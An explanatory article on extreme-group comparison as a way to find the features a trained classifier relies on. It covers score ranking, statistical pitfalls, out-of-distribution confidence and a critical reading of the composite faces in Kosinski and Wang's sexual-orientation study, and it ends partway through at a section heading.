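# Comparing a classifier's most extreme inputs to find the features it relies on

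## How inputs are ranked, selected and compared

Extreme-group comparison is a way to find out what a trained classifier has learned. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or pieces of text, into classes. Most classifiers first give each input a score for each class. A researcher can rank a collection of inputs by their scores for one class, then look for traits that separate the highest-scoring inputs from the lowest-scoring ones. If nearly all the photographs with the highest "boat" scores show open water, and those with the lowest scores show none, the classifier may rely on water.

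Researchers have used the method on classifiers of faces, retinal photographs and police mugshots, and on individual parts of image and language models. When applied to a class score, it needs only the model's outputs and a collection of inputs. Its weakness is that two groups of photographs that differ in one trait usually differ in many others. Some of these traits are relied-on features, which change the score when they alone change, while the rest are correlated traits, which don't.

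### Scores, logits, probabilities and decision boundaries

The introductory example in Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the image consists of 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a function that turns these into ten numbers, called scores, one for each class. A researcher can rank inputs by their scores for a given class.

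In the simplest case the function is linear. It multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A deep network puts many layers of calculation in place of this single sum, but it too ends with one raw number per class. Machine-learning researchers call these raw numbers logits. They can be negative and they do not add up to anything in particular, so most classifiers pass them through a function called softmax, which rescales them into positive numbers that sum to one. For three classes with logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the softmax probability of the first class is

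exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

With logits of 5, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 148.4, 1 and 1, so the first class gets a softmax probability of 148.4 / 150.4, or about 0.99.

The predicted class is normally the one with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat. Wehrwein states in *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent* that points on the same side of it are in the same class. With more classes, the boundary is where the two highest logits are equal.

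A classifier for two classes often has a single output and a threshold. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes one that separates drawings that contain a closed outline from drawings whose outline has a gap. The threshold was 0 during training. For each new style of drawing, the researchers tried 100 thresholds across the interval that held 95% of the logits and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. Moving the threshold changes the predicted class of some inputs but not their order, so the most extreme inputs stay the same. The groups with the highest and lowest outputs usually exclude inputs close to the threshold, which the model is most likely to get wrong.

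### The procedure

An extreme-group comparison has six steps:

1. Choose a collection of inputs.
2. Run the model on every input and record its score for the class of interest.
3. Sort the inputs by that score.
4. Take the *k* inputs with the highest scores and the *k* inputs with the lowest. These are the extreme examples.
5. Compare the two groups and list the traits that differ.
6. State a candidate feature, in words precise enough for someone to test it on other inputs.

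*Visualize Image Classifications Using Maximal and Minimal Activating Images*, a tutorial from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, gives a small worked example. It retrains GoogLeNet, an existing image network, on 60% of a set of 978 photographs of nine kinds of food. Another 20% are used to monitor the training, and the rest form a test set, on which the network gets 90% right. Sushi is one of the weaker classes. To see why, the tutorial sorts the test images labelled "sushi" by their sushi score.

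The four highest-scoring images look alike, each showing many round shapes packed closely together. The nine lowest are more mixed, and at least two show sashimi mislabeled as sushi, so their low scores were correct. The low-scoring images were more useful for finding bad labels than for finding features. MathWorks concludes from the two groups that sushi, for this network, means "multiple, clustered, round-shaped things". This is a reasonable candidate feature in the sense of step 6, but the evidence for it is weak. The test set is a fifth of 978 photographs, or about 22 per class on average, and sushi has fewer because it is underrepresented in the data. MathWorks also did not photograph the same pieces spread apart and score them again, which would have shown whether the clustering itself raises the score.

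### Origins, and two neighbouring methods

Researchers first ranked inputs by a unit's activation rather than by a class score. A unit is a single neuron, channel or direction inside a network, and its activation is the number it produces for an input. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described finding the training or test images that activate a unit most. They noted that it was unclear how many images to keep and how to combine them, and that the high activation might come from only part of each image, which is hard to pick out by eye. They then moved on to a different technique.

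In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a very large network on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos and found that one of its units separated faces from other pictures. As evidence, they printed the 48 images, out of 37,000 in the test set, to which the unit responded most strongly. They cautioned that selecting images this way may fit noise.

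Two 2013 papers made ranking real image patches a regular tool for studying convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) treated one unit at a time as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million image regions outside the training data, sorted the regions by activation, discarded any that overlapped a higher-scoring one, and displayed the top regions. Some units responded to people or text, others to arrays of dots or shiny reflections. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) displayed the nine patches from held-out images that most strongly activated each channel, each next to a reconstruction of the structure in the patch that had activated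 the channel. For one channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass in the background. *CS 4803 / 7643*, a deep learning class, now teaches the technique as picking a layer and a channel, running many images through the network and recording the channel's values.

These early displays mostly showed only the top-ranked inputs. Including the bottom-ranked inputs provides a comparison, since a trait that appears throughout the top nine images may be just as common in the other images.

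A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of one image that most influence its score, while extreme-group comparison is used to find what many images share. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. In the food example, a heat map of the most sushi-like photograph covered the sushi and parts of the plate and table.

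A program can synthesise an image, rather than select one from a collection, by adjusting the pixels step by step until the score is as high as possible. Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image that maximised the class score minus a penalty on large pixel values. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that synthesis separates the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them. Molnar gives the standard example in a chapter also called *Feature Visualization*. If the real images with the highest activation all show a dog and a tennis ball, they don't reveal whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both. However, synthesis without constraints tends to produce high-frequency noise that no camera would record, and synthesis usually yields a single extreme picture. A collection of real images also lets a researcher look at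 moderate activations, which Olah and colleagues consider a big advantage.

### Which inputs to include

Held-out inputs are usually the better collection, because a model may score its training examples highly just because it fitted them individually. The model is also more likely to make mistakes on held-out inputs. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, studied a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A simple classifier applied to the network's middle layers already got every training image right, while the network itself got about 94% of the test images right. A ranking of the training images would therefore contain few or no mistakes, and would not show which features cause the network's errors. Which inputs count as extreme also depends on the collection. Hoyt and Owen point out that images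 typical of the training set may not be typical once the model is in use.

Wrong predictions belong among the extreme examples if the aim is to learn what produces a high score. Among the CIFAR-10 images, Hoyt and Owen found cats that the network had classified as dogs with high confidence. Such an image can be the most informative of the top examples for "dog", because whatever raised the score was present without a dog. Keeping only correct predictions removes these images. It also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the top group then contains only dogs and the bottom group only non-dogs, so every trait that distinguishes dogs from other things will separate the groups, whether the network uses it or not.

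Published values of *k* range from the four and nine images in the food tutorial to the 48 of Le and colleagues. A small *k* gives the sharpest contrast, but a few odd or nearly identical inputs can skew the result, which is why Girshick and colleagues filtered out overlapping regions. A larger *k* makes the averages more stable but weakens the contrast by including more ordinary inputs.

The meaning of a low score depends on the number of classes. With two classes and a single output, the inputs that score lowest for one class score highest for the other, so the two extremes are the model's clearest cases of each class. With nine or a thousand classes, a low score for sushi indicates only that the image is not sushi. The lowest-scoring group might hold pizzas, hamburgers and salads, depending mostly on what else is in the collection. One remedy is to compare the highest-scoring images for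 two classes, such as sushi and sashimi. Another, which MathWorks chose, is to rank only the images labeled as the class being studied.

Ranking inputs within a class can mislead too. Hoyt and Owen also worked with small grey pictures of clothing. They represented each picture by the outputs of one layer in the network, found the direction along which pictures of one class varied most, and ranked the pictures by their position along it. The ends of this ranking look much like those of a ranking by class score. For bags, one end held purses with handles standing well clear of the body, and the other held clutches and satchels. For sandals, the ends were flat soles and high heels. The ends for trousers showed no striking difference. The network classified 983 of the 1,000 test bags correctly, so it handled both kinds of bag. The obvious contrast between them therefore explains very little about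 why it labels a picture "bag".

### Ranking by logit and ranking by probability

Ranking inputs by logit can give a different order than ranking them by softmax probability. The table lists four inputs to a three-class model, which predicts the first class for all four.

| Logits | Logit of first class | Softmax probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7, 0) | 8 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.99 | 4.3 |
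| (20, 0, 0) | 20 | 1.00 | 19.3 |
| (40, 0, 0) | 40 | 1.00 | 39.3 |

The first input ranks above the second by logit but below it by probability, because softmax compares a class with its rivals. The first input has a high logit for the first class and a nearly as high one for the second, as a plate holding both sushi and sashimi might. Olah and colleagues describe logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as how likely each class is given that evidence. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores to synthesise their images because a program can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. But softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits, so (5, 0, 0) and (105, 100, 100) produce identical probabilities even though their logits for the first class differ by 100.

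Ranking by logit finds images rich in whatever counts towards sushi, while ranking by probability finds images that the model assigns to sushi and nothing else. Researchers do not always make clear which they used. The food tutorial describes ranking images by the sushi neuron in the layer before the softmax, but its code sorts them by the network's final output, which is the probability.

Probabilities also saturate near 1. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) notes that, at limited decimal precision, the softmax output stops changing when the largest logit rises further. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the last two inputs in the table both get a probability of exactly 1, so sorting by probability cannot separate them. *Five Points* met this problem when choosing the best crop of a photograph, because several crops had probabilities near 100%. It ranked them instead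 by log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which rises with the probability *p* but has no upper limit. Statisticians also call this quantity the logit, which often causes confusion. It equals the class's raw logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other raw logits, and computing it this way avoids the rounding problem.

Inputs can also be ranked by overall confidence instead of the score for a chosen class. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists three measures of confidence: the highest class probability; the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities; and the negative entropy, which is large when one class holds nearly all the probability. With two classes, these measures always rank inputs in the same order, but with more classes they can disagree. For example, an input with probabilities 0.60, 0.40 and 0 has a higher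 top probability and a higher negative entropy than one with 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, but its margin is smaller (0.20 compared with 0.325).

Engineers often divide all logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax, so that the probabilities better match how often the model is right. This does not change the predicted class, but it can change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, logits of (8, 6, 0) and (3, 0, 0) give confidences of 0.88 and 0.91 at a temperature of 1, but 0.72 and 0.69 at a temperature of 2, so the two inputs swap places. Such swaps require at least three classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives the condition for a swap and concludes that swaps affect very few inputs.

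### Comparing the two groups

Researchers usually compare the inputs by eye. Girshick and colleagues and Zeiler and Fergus both relied on people looking at rows of pictures, which is still the quickest way to form a hypothesis. But people notice objects before textures or backgrounds, as the channel that responded to grass illustrates, and they also find patterns they expect. A simple precaution is to mix the two groups and ask someone who has not seen the scores to sort them again.

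Averaging replaces each group with one composite image. A researcher aligns the images and takes the mean value at every pixel. In portraits, for example, the eyes are aligned to the same pixels. The composite can reveal small differences in shape or shading that are not visible in any single picture. The method needs inputs with a common layout, and it hides variety within a group. For example, if half of a group faces left and half faces right, the composite faces neither way. Girshick and colleagues avoided averaging because they wanted to see the different kinds of image that activate a unit.

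Researchers can compare the two groups by measuring a trait of every input, such as an image's brightness or the width of a jaw, and comparing the averages. Others can check the result, but it covers only the traits that someone thought to measure. Testing many traits also produces false findings: of 100 traits that don't truly differ between the groups, about five will appear to differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so researchers need a second sample to confirm any differences they find. More recently, researchers have given both groups to a language model and asked it to describe the difference in words. This produces a list of possible differences quickly, but they still have to be checked.

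Two statistics recur in such comparisons. The first is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Suppose three faces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two other images score 0.6 and 0.2. The face scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on the mix of classes. The face unit of Le and colleagues reached an accuracy of 81.7%, but calling every test image a non-face would already have scored 64.8%. An AUC from the extreme examples alone will normally be higher than one from the whole collection, because the difficult inputs in the middle are missing.

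The second is Cohen's *d*, a measure of effect size, meaning how large a difference is and not merely whether it exists. It divides the difference between two group averages by their pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of values within the groups:

*d* = (m₁ − m₂) / s, where s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2).

Here m, s and n are the average, standard deviation and size of the group shown by the subscript. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

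That rule misleads when the groups come from the ends of a ranking. Suppose a trait and the score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, so the trait accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores. If a researcher splits the whole collection at the middle, the trait differs between the halves by a *d* of about 0.32. Between the top and bottom tenths, *d* is about 0.71. Between the top and bottom hundredths, it is about 1.09, a large effect by the rule of thumb, even though the correlation is still 0.2.

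## A constructed classifier whose features are known

Nobody can look up which features a trained network relies on, so it is hard to tell whether an extreme-group comparison has found the right ones. A classifier written as a formula avoids this difficulty, because the formula lists its features. Take a model that scores each input by two traits,

s = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂,

and predicts "boat" when *s* is above 0. In a photograph, x₁ might be the amount of open water and x₂ the height of the tallest mast. The two traits are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then follows the same curve, since its variance is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Both traits are relied-on features. Raising x₁ alone by 1 adds 0.8 to the score, and raising x₂ alone by 1 adds 0.6.

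### The gap between the groups

Suppose a researcher ranks a very large collection by *s* and compares the top 1% with the bottom 1%. To work out how far the groups differ in a trait xⱼ, divide the trait into a part that follows the score and a remainder *r*:

xⱼ = b·s + r, where b = Cov(xⱼ, s) / Var(s).

The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the variance, Var, is the covariance of a quantity with itself. This choice of *b* leaves a remainder that has no correlation with the score. When the traits and the score jointly follow bell curves, the remainder is also independent of the score, so selecting inputs by score leaves its average at 0. The average of the trait in either group is therefore *b* times the group's average score, and

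gap in xⱼ = [Cov(xⱼ, s) / Var(s)] × gap in average score.

The formula also holds for other distributions, as long as the average of the trait changes in a straight line with the score.

The top 1% of a standard normal distribution starts at 2.33. The average score beyond that point is the height of the curve there divided by the share of inputs beyond it, 0.02665 / 0.01, or about 2.67. The bottom 1% averages −2.67, so the gap in score is 5.33. Multiplying this gap by each feature's covariance with the score, 0.8 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂, gives feature gaps of about 4.3 and 3.2. The method works here, since both features stand out and the one with the larger weight has the larger gap.

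### A correlated trait

A third trait, x₃, could be the length of visible horizon. It does not appear in the formula, but it has a correlation of 0.9 with the amount of water and none with the height of the mast. Its covariance with the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so its gap is 0.72 × 5.33, or about 3.8.

| Trait | Correlation with score | Gap between top and bottom 1% | Change in score when the trait alone rises by 1 |
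|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (water) | 0.80 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| x₂ (mast) | 0.60 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| x₃ (horizon) | 0.72 | 3.8 | 0 |

The horizon, which the classifier ignores, separates the groups better than the mast, which it uses. Cohen's *d* is also higher for the horizon (about 5.3) than for the mast (about 3.9). A larger collection doesn't help, because the gap of 3.8 is a real difference between the groups, not a sampling accident.

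Comparing borderline inputs doesn't help much either. The formula also applies to inputs slightly above and slightly below the threshold, so all three gaps shrink in the same proportion and the horizon's gap is still larger than the mast's. One weak clue is that water and mast have a correlation of almost −1 among borderline photographs, because their contributions must nearly cancel when the score is close to 0. The correlation between horizon and mast is only about −0.78. A real classifier with hundreds of features would not show such a clear pattern.

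If the researcher has measured all three traits, fitting the score to them by linear regression recovers the weights 0.8, 0.6 and 0. But if the researcher hasn't measured water, the same regression gives the horizon a weight of 0.72. The reliable test is to lengthen the horizon while keeping the water and the mast fixed, which leaves the score unchanged. This takes one line of arithmetic with a formula, but with a photograph it requires an edit that changes only the horizon.

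### What extreme groups gain and what they inflate

Psychologists also compare extreme groups. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) traces the design to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 gave mental tests to the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32. The design's main attraction is statistical power, the chance of detecting a relationship that really exists.

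For a fixed number of inputs, a standard measure of the strength of the test rises by a factor of

√(1 + zh/p),

where *p* is the share of inputs taken from each end, *z* the cut-off on the bell curve and *h* the height of the curve at the cut-off. The expression under the root is the variance of the score among the selected inputs. It is about 1.86 for the outer quarters and 7.2 for the outer hundredths. So 100 images from the outer hundredths reveal a weak linear trend about as well as 720 images picked at random. This suits the study of classifiers, because a computer can score a million images overnight but a person can look closely at only a few hundred.

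The gain depends on that shortage. If a program has already measured the trait in every image, discarding the middle throws away information, and Preacher and colleagues advise against it. In 1961 the statistician Leonard Feldt found that when a researcher compares the averages of two groups taken from opposite ends of a fixed collection, the best share to take from each end is about 25 to 27%. For a trait only weakly related to the score, the top and bottom 1% of a collection hold less than a fifth of the information in the top and bottom 27%. Geneticists have reached similar figures. In the simulations of *Extreme sampling design in genetic association mapping of quantitative trait loci*, taking between 20% and 40% from each tail could give as much statistical power as analysing everyone, provided the effect was fairly large.

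The same selection spreads out the scores, which inflates correlations as well as Cohen's *d*. A correlation of 0.2 in the whole collection becomes about 0.27 in the top and bottom quarters combined, and 0.48 in the top and bottom 1% combined. Preacher and colleagues therefore warn against using such a figure to describe the population or pooling it with others in a meta-analysis.

The unstandardised slope, which is the gap in the trait divided by the gap in the classifier score (*b* in the formula above), has no such bias. For a trait with a correlation of 0.2, the slope is 0.2 both between the two halves of the collection (0.32 / 1.60) and between the outer hundredths (1.07 / 5.33). A researcher who reports the gaps in both the trait and the score lets readers compare results from groups of different sizes.

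*How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* defends the design by pointing out that it inflates only real correlations, so a true correlation of zero stays at zero on average. This offers some protection against noise but not against the horizon, which does correlate with the score.

Extreme scores are also partly due to luck. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people measured twice, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two measurements. Only about 76% of those in the top or bottom quarter on the first measurement were still there on the second. A fixed classifier always gives the same file the same score, but cropping the photograph differently or training a second network on the same data can change which inputs are most extreme.

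Finally, the design assumes that the trait and the score are related in the same way in the omitted middle as at the ends. Feldt recommended the design "only when the assumption of linearity is strongly tenable". There is often no reason to expect this of a classifier, and two small changes to the formula show what happens when the assumption fails.

### A rare mark with a large effect

Suppose the score follows a standard normal distribution, except that 0.5% of the photographs carry a watermark that adds 4 to their score. The top 1% begins at a score of about 2.55. About 93% of the watermarked photographs score above that point, and they make up about 46% of the top 1%. In the top 0.1%, fewer than one photograph in a thousand lacks the watermark. The bottom 1% contains practically no watermarked photographs.

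Someone looking at these groups would correctly conclude that the classifier relies on the watermark, but would be wrong to conclude that the watermark explains most of its predictions. The watermark changes the predicted class only when a photograph carries it and would otherwise have scored between −4 and 0, which is true of about 0.25% of inputs. It accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

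A wider top group better shows how few high-scoring inputs carry the mark, about 5% of the top tenth, but it also makes the mark harder to find. *Digging into the extremes* describes the same trade-off in genetics. In one of its examples, people above the 90th percentile of a trait were the most likely to carry a rare variant of the gene HIF1A, while the probability fell as low as 0 below the 10th percentile. Widening the two groups towards the middle added people but lowered the power to detect such variants.

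About three in a million photographs with scores within 0.5 of the threshold have the watermark. Comparing borderline inputs would therefore not reveal it, and an account of the close decisions would be correct without it.

With nothing else in the photographs changed, removing the watermark affects far fewer predictions than adding it. Erasing it from every photograph that has it changes one prediction in 400. Adding it to every photograph that lacks it changes almost every negative prediction to "boat", which affects about half of the collection. The first figure measures how much the watermark matters in the present data, and the second measures how much it could matter if someone learned of it and began adding it on purpose.

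### A trait used only near the boundary

A trait can also matter only in close cases. Let the score be

s = x₁ when x₁ is more than 0.5 away from 0, and
s = x₁ + 0.5x₂ otherwise.

This classifier uses the mast only when the amount of water is not enough to determine the class, which happens for 38% of inputs. In almost a third of those, or about 12% of all inputs, the mast reverses the prediction that water alone would have given.

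This does not show up in the extremes. A photograph in the zone where the mast counts would need an x₂ above about 3.65 to reach the top 1%. Values that high are very rare, so such photographs make up only about 0.06% of the top group. The gap in x₂ between the top and bottom 1% is less than 0.01. With 100 photographs in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.14.

The mast is easy to find by comparing borderline inputs. Every photograph with a score between −0.5 and 0.5 lies in the zone where the mast feature, x₂, affects the score. The average x₂ differs by about 0.68 between photographs scoring just above 0 and those scoring just below, while the average x₁, the amount of water, differs by only about 0.13. The mast has the larger gap despite its smaller weight because the amount of water hardly varies within this zone.

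This example also shows that changing one trait at a time has a limit, because the result depends on which inputs the researcher edits. If the researcher edits only the mast in the highest-scoring photographs, the score stays the same in all but a few, and the mast appears irrelevant. The same edit to a borderline photograph changes the score and may change the class.

In practice, the share of inputs near a boundary varies considerably. *ADS-C* (2026) measured the margin between the two most probable classes for strong image classifiers on three benchmarks. For between 2.4% and 13.4% of inputs, the top class was less than 2.7 times as probable as the second, which corresponds to a margin below one unit on a logarithmic scale. On CIFAR-10, one of the benchmarks, the median top probability was above 0.99999. A trait used only in close cases would therefore affect fewer inputs than in the constructed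 example, but those inputs would include many of the ones the classifier gets wrong.

### Patterns that arise by chance

The calculations so far assume groups large enough for stable averages. Researchers who compare pictures by eye often use very few, so traits unrelated to the score can also seem to separate the groups.

Take five images from each end of a ranking and check 40 traits, such as "contains a person" or "taken outdoors". Assume that each trait is present in half of all images, independently of the other traits and of the score. A trait will look like a finding if it appears in at least four images of one group and at most one of the other. For five images, the chance of at least four is 6/32, and so is the chance of at most one. Since either group may be the one with more, the chance that a given trait looks like a finding is

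2 × (6/32)² = 72/1024, or about 7%.

The chance that at least one of the 40 traits does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0703)⁴⁰, or about 95%, and on average nearly three will. Even the perfect pattern, where all five images on one side have the trait and none on the other side do, appears for at least one trait in about 7.5% of such comparisons.

Larger groups make false findings much less likely. If a trait must still appear in at least 80% of one group and at most 20% of the other, the chance of at least one false finding among the 40 traits falls to about 21% with ten images per group and 0.3% with twenty. Real traits are seldom independent, since images of beaches often also show sand, sky and swimmers, so 40 traits may provide far fewer than 40 separate chances for a false finding. But a person looking at ten pictures can notice many more than 40 things about them, and rarely writes down the ones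 that failed to separate the groups.

Five borderline images from each side of the threshold would produce just as many false patterns as five from each extreme. Editing any of the 40 traits would leave the score unchanged, showing that the classifier does not rely on that trait. Checking a second sample is easier, and a given unrelated trait has only a 3.5% chance of separating two new groups of five in the same direction.

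### High scores far from the training data

A collection of inputs from elsewhere may differ from the training data more than a held-out test set usually does, and classifiers can give very high scores to inputs unlike any they were trained on. The linear formula at the start of this section does this. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 scores 1.4, which converts to a two-class probability of 0.80. The input x₁ = 10, x₂ = 10 scores 14, which converts to 0.9999992, although each trait is ten standard deviations from its average and no training set would contain such a case.

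*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of deep networks behaves the same way. ReLU networks are built from units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

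In the proof, an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, so it moves outwards in a straight line. It cannot return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex, and there are only finitely many of them, so it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that region, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights there, one logit will, for almost every direction, outgrow all the others without limit, and its softmax probability will approach 1. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) similarly argues that the outermost regions extend indefinitely, because there is no data beyond them to create further boundaries, and that the network goes on applying whatever function it had at the edge of the data.

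Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, observed this in constructed data with two traits. Near the training data, the probabilities from their ReLU networks matched the true frequencies reasonably well. At points several times further out, and at points ten times further than that, most of the networks gave one class a probability of about 1. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions return to a default away from the training data, stayed at about 0.5.

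The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, since pixel values cannot grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real and artificial images. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. When they searched near each noise image for the version the network was most confident about, the average rose to 1.00. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports similar confidence for a standard network, with 0.98 on its own test images and 0.84 on house numbers.

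These averages don't mean that foreign images will fill the top of a ranking. In the experiment by Hein and colleagues, ranking by confidence separated the CIFAR-10 test images from the house numbers with an AUC of 0.85, so a house number outranked a test image in about 15% of pairs. Confidence on noise varies widely. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a handwritten-digit classifier had 91% confidence on random noise. The digit network of Hein and colleagues averaged 46% on their noise, and that of Tang and colleagues averaged 11%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

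In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found the opposite tendency. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as corrupted photographs and sketches. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions usually drifted towards a cautious constant, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. They propose that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed constants in the network dominate the output. Inputs designed to fool the network were an exception.

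The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, while Kang and colleagues studied images and text within the normal range of values. In an extreme-group comparison, ordinary unfamiliar photographs are therefore less of a danger than one would expect from the theorem, but inputs with abnormally large values, or inputs optimised by a program to score highly, can still make up most of the top group.

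Training can reduce the problem. Tang and colleagues generated ambiguous images and trained their network to classify them with low confidence. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 84% to 13%, but on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like those in CIFAR-10, it fell only from 86% to 65%. The error rate on ordinary test images also rose, from 5.8% to 7.5%.

A researcher also cannot remove unfamiliar inputs by discarding those with unusual scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that methods based on logits detect whether a prediction is unconfident, not whether the input is unfamiliar. In the linear formula, an input with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = −13.3 scores almost exactly 0, so it would join the borderline group, although it is even further from the training data than the input that scored 14. Changing one trait at a time would correctly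 recover the weights at both points, but a researcher would have to compare the inputs themselves with the training data to discover that the classifier had never been fitted to inputs like these.

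## Composite faces from a sexual-orientation classifier

A composite image combines the faces at one end of a classifier's ranking into a single picture. Kosinski and Wang's Stanford University study, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, used composites to describe a classifier built to distinguish gay people from straight people by their photographs. The study came out as a preprint in 2017 and in a psychology journal in 2018. Kosinski and Wang interpreted the composites mainly as evidence of differences in face shape with a biological origin, while critics pointed to the glasses, make-up and camera angles in the same pictures.

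According to The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, the researchers downloaded about 300,000 photographs from an American dating website and kept those that showed a single, clear face. This left 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, with gay and straight men and women equally represented. Everyone in the sample was white, and the sexual-orientation labels came from their dating profiles.

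VGG-Face, an existing network for recognising individuals, converted each photograph into a long list of numbers. A logistic regression then combined these numbers into a score, using a weighted sum. With one photograph per person, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five, it reached 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges shown the same photographs correctly picked which of two men was gay 61% of the time, and which of two women 54% of the time.

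### Building and reading the composites

Kosinski and Wang averaged the faces that the classifier rated most likely to be gay and those it rated most likely to be straight, with separate composites for men and women. Leuner's master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study* (2018), repeated the work with new photographs. Leuner ranked the photographs by score, separately for white and Asian people, removed those in which the head was turned sideways by 11 degrees or more, and made composites from the top 150 and the bottom 150. He ranked by the classifier's score, not the person's stated orientation, so a straight man with a high enough score would appear in the "gay" composite.

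Leuner's software aligned the faces by locating the eyes, nose, mouth and other landmarks in each photograph and averaging their positions to get a target face. It divided every photograph into triangles between the landmarks, stretched each triangle to fit the target, and averaged the pixels across photographs. The software failed to find a face in some photographs, but every composite combines at least 100 faces.

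In their own composites, Kosinski and Wang saw narrower jaws, longer noses, larger foreheads and less facial hair on gay men than on straight men. Lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. Kosinski and Wang also listed differences unrelated to anatomy. Lesbians wore less eye make-up, smiled less and had higher necklines than straight women, and a shadow on the foreheads of straight men and lesbians suggested baseball caps. The researchers checked the individual photographs to confirm this.

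Kosinski and Wang connected the face shapes with prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to male fetuses being exposed to too little androgen, a class of male sex hormones, and female fetuses to too much. Since androgens also shape the face, the theory predicts that gay men will have somewhat more feminine faces and lesbians somewhat more masculine ones. Kosinski and Wang say that their results do not prove the theory, but they argue that agreement with it makes the classifier more credible, because it suggests that the classifier responds to faces and not to something incidental. This argument relies on the assumption that nothing else would produce the same composites.

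### What an average face hides

A composite face can have a quality that few of the faces in it share. Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, began making composite portraits in the late 1870s, hoping to find the typical face of groups such as violent criminals. He exposed one photographic plate briefly to each of several portraits, with the eyes in the same position. Galton remarked that the composite looked more respectable than the convicts in it. The irregular features that made each man look villainous varied between men, so they faded out. In 1882 he and the physician Frederick Mahomed compared composites of tuberculosis patients with composites of other patients and found no face typical of the disease. When the psychologists Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman averaged faces by computer in 1990, people rated composites of 16 or more faces as more attractive than the individual faces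 were on average.

Averaging also makes it impossible to tell whether many people have a trait weakly or a few have it strongly. If 30 of 150 men wear dark-framed glasses of the same shape, the composite shows a frame one-fifth as dark as a real one. Frames of different shapes leave only a smudge. A faint beard in the composite can come from many men with sparse stubble or a few with full beards.

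Kosinski and Wang suggested that the faint beard in their gay male composite might reflect low exposure to androgens, which would make facial hair grow more sparsely. But the composite would look much the same if gay men could grow beards as thick as straight men's and more of them shaved. Counting beards in the individual photographs would distinguish the two explanations, as the researchers' check for baseball caps did for the shadow on the forehead.

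### Make-up, glasses and camera angles

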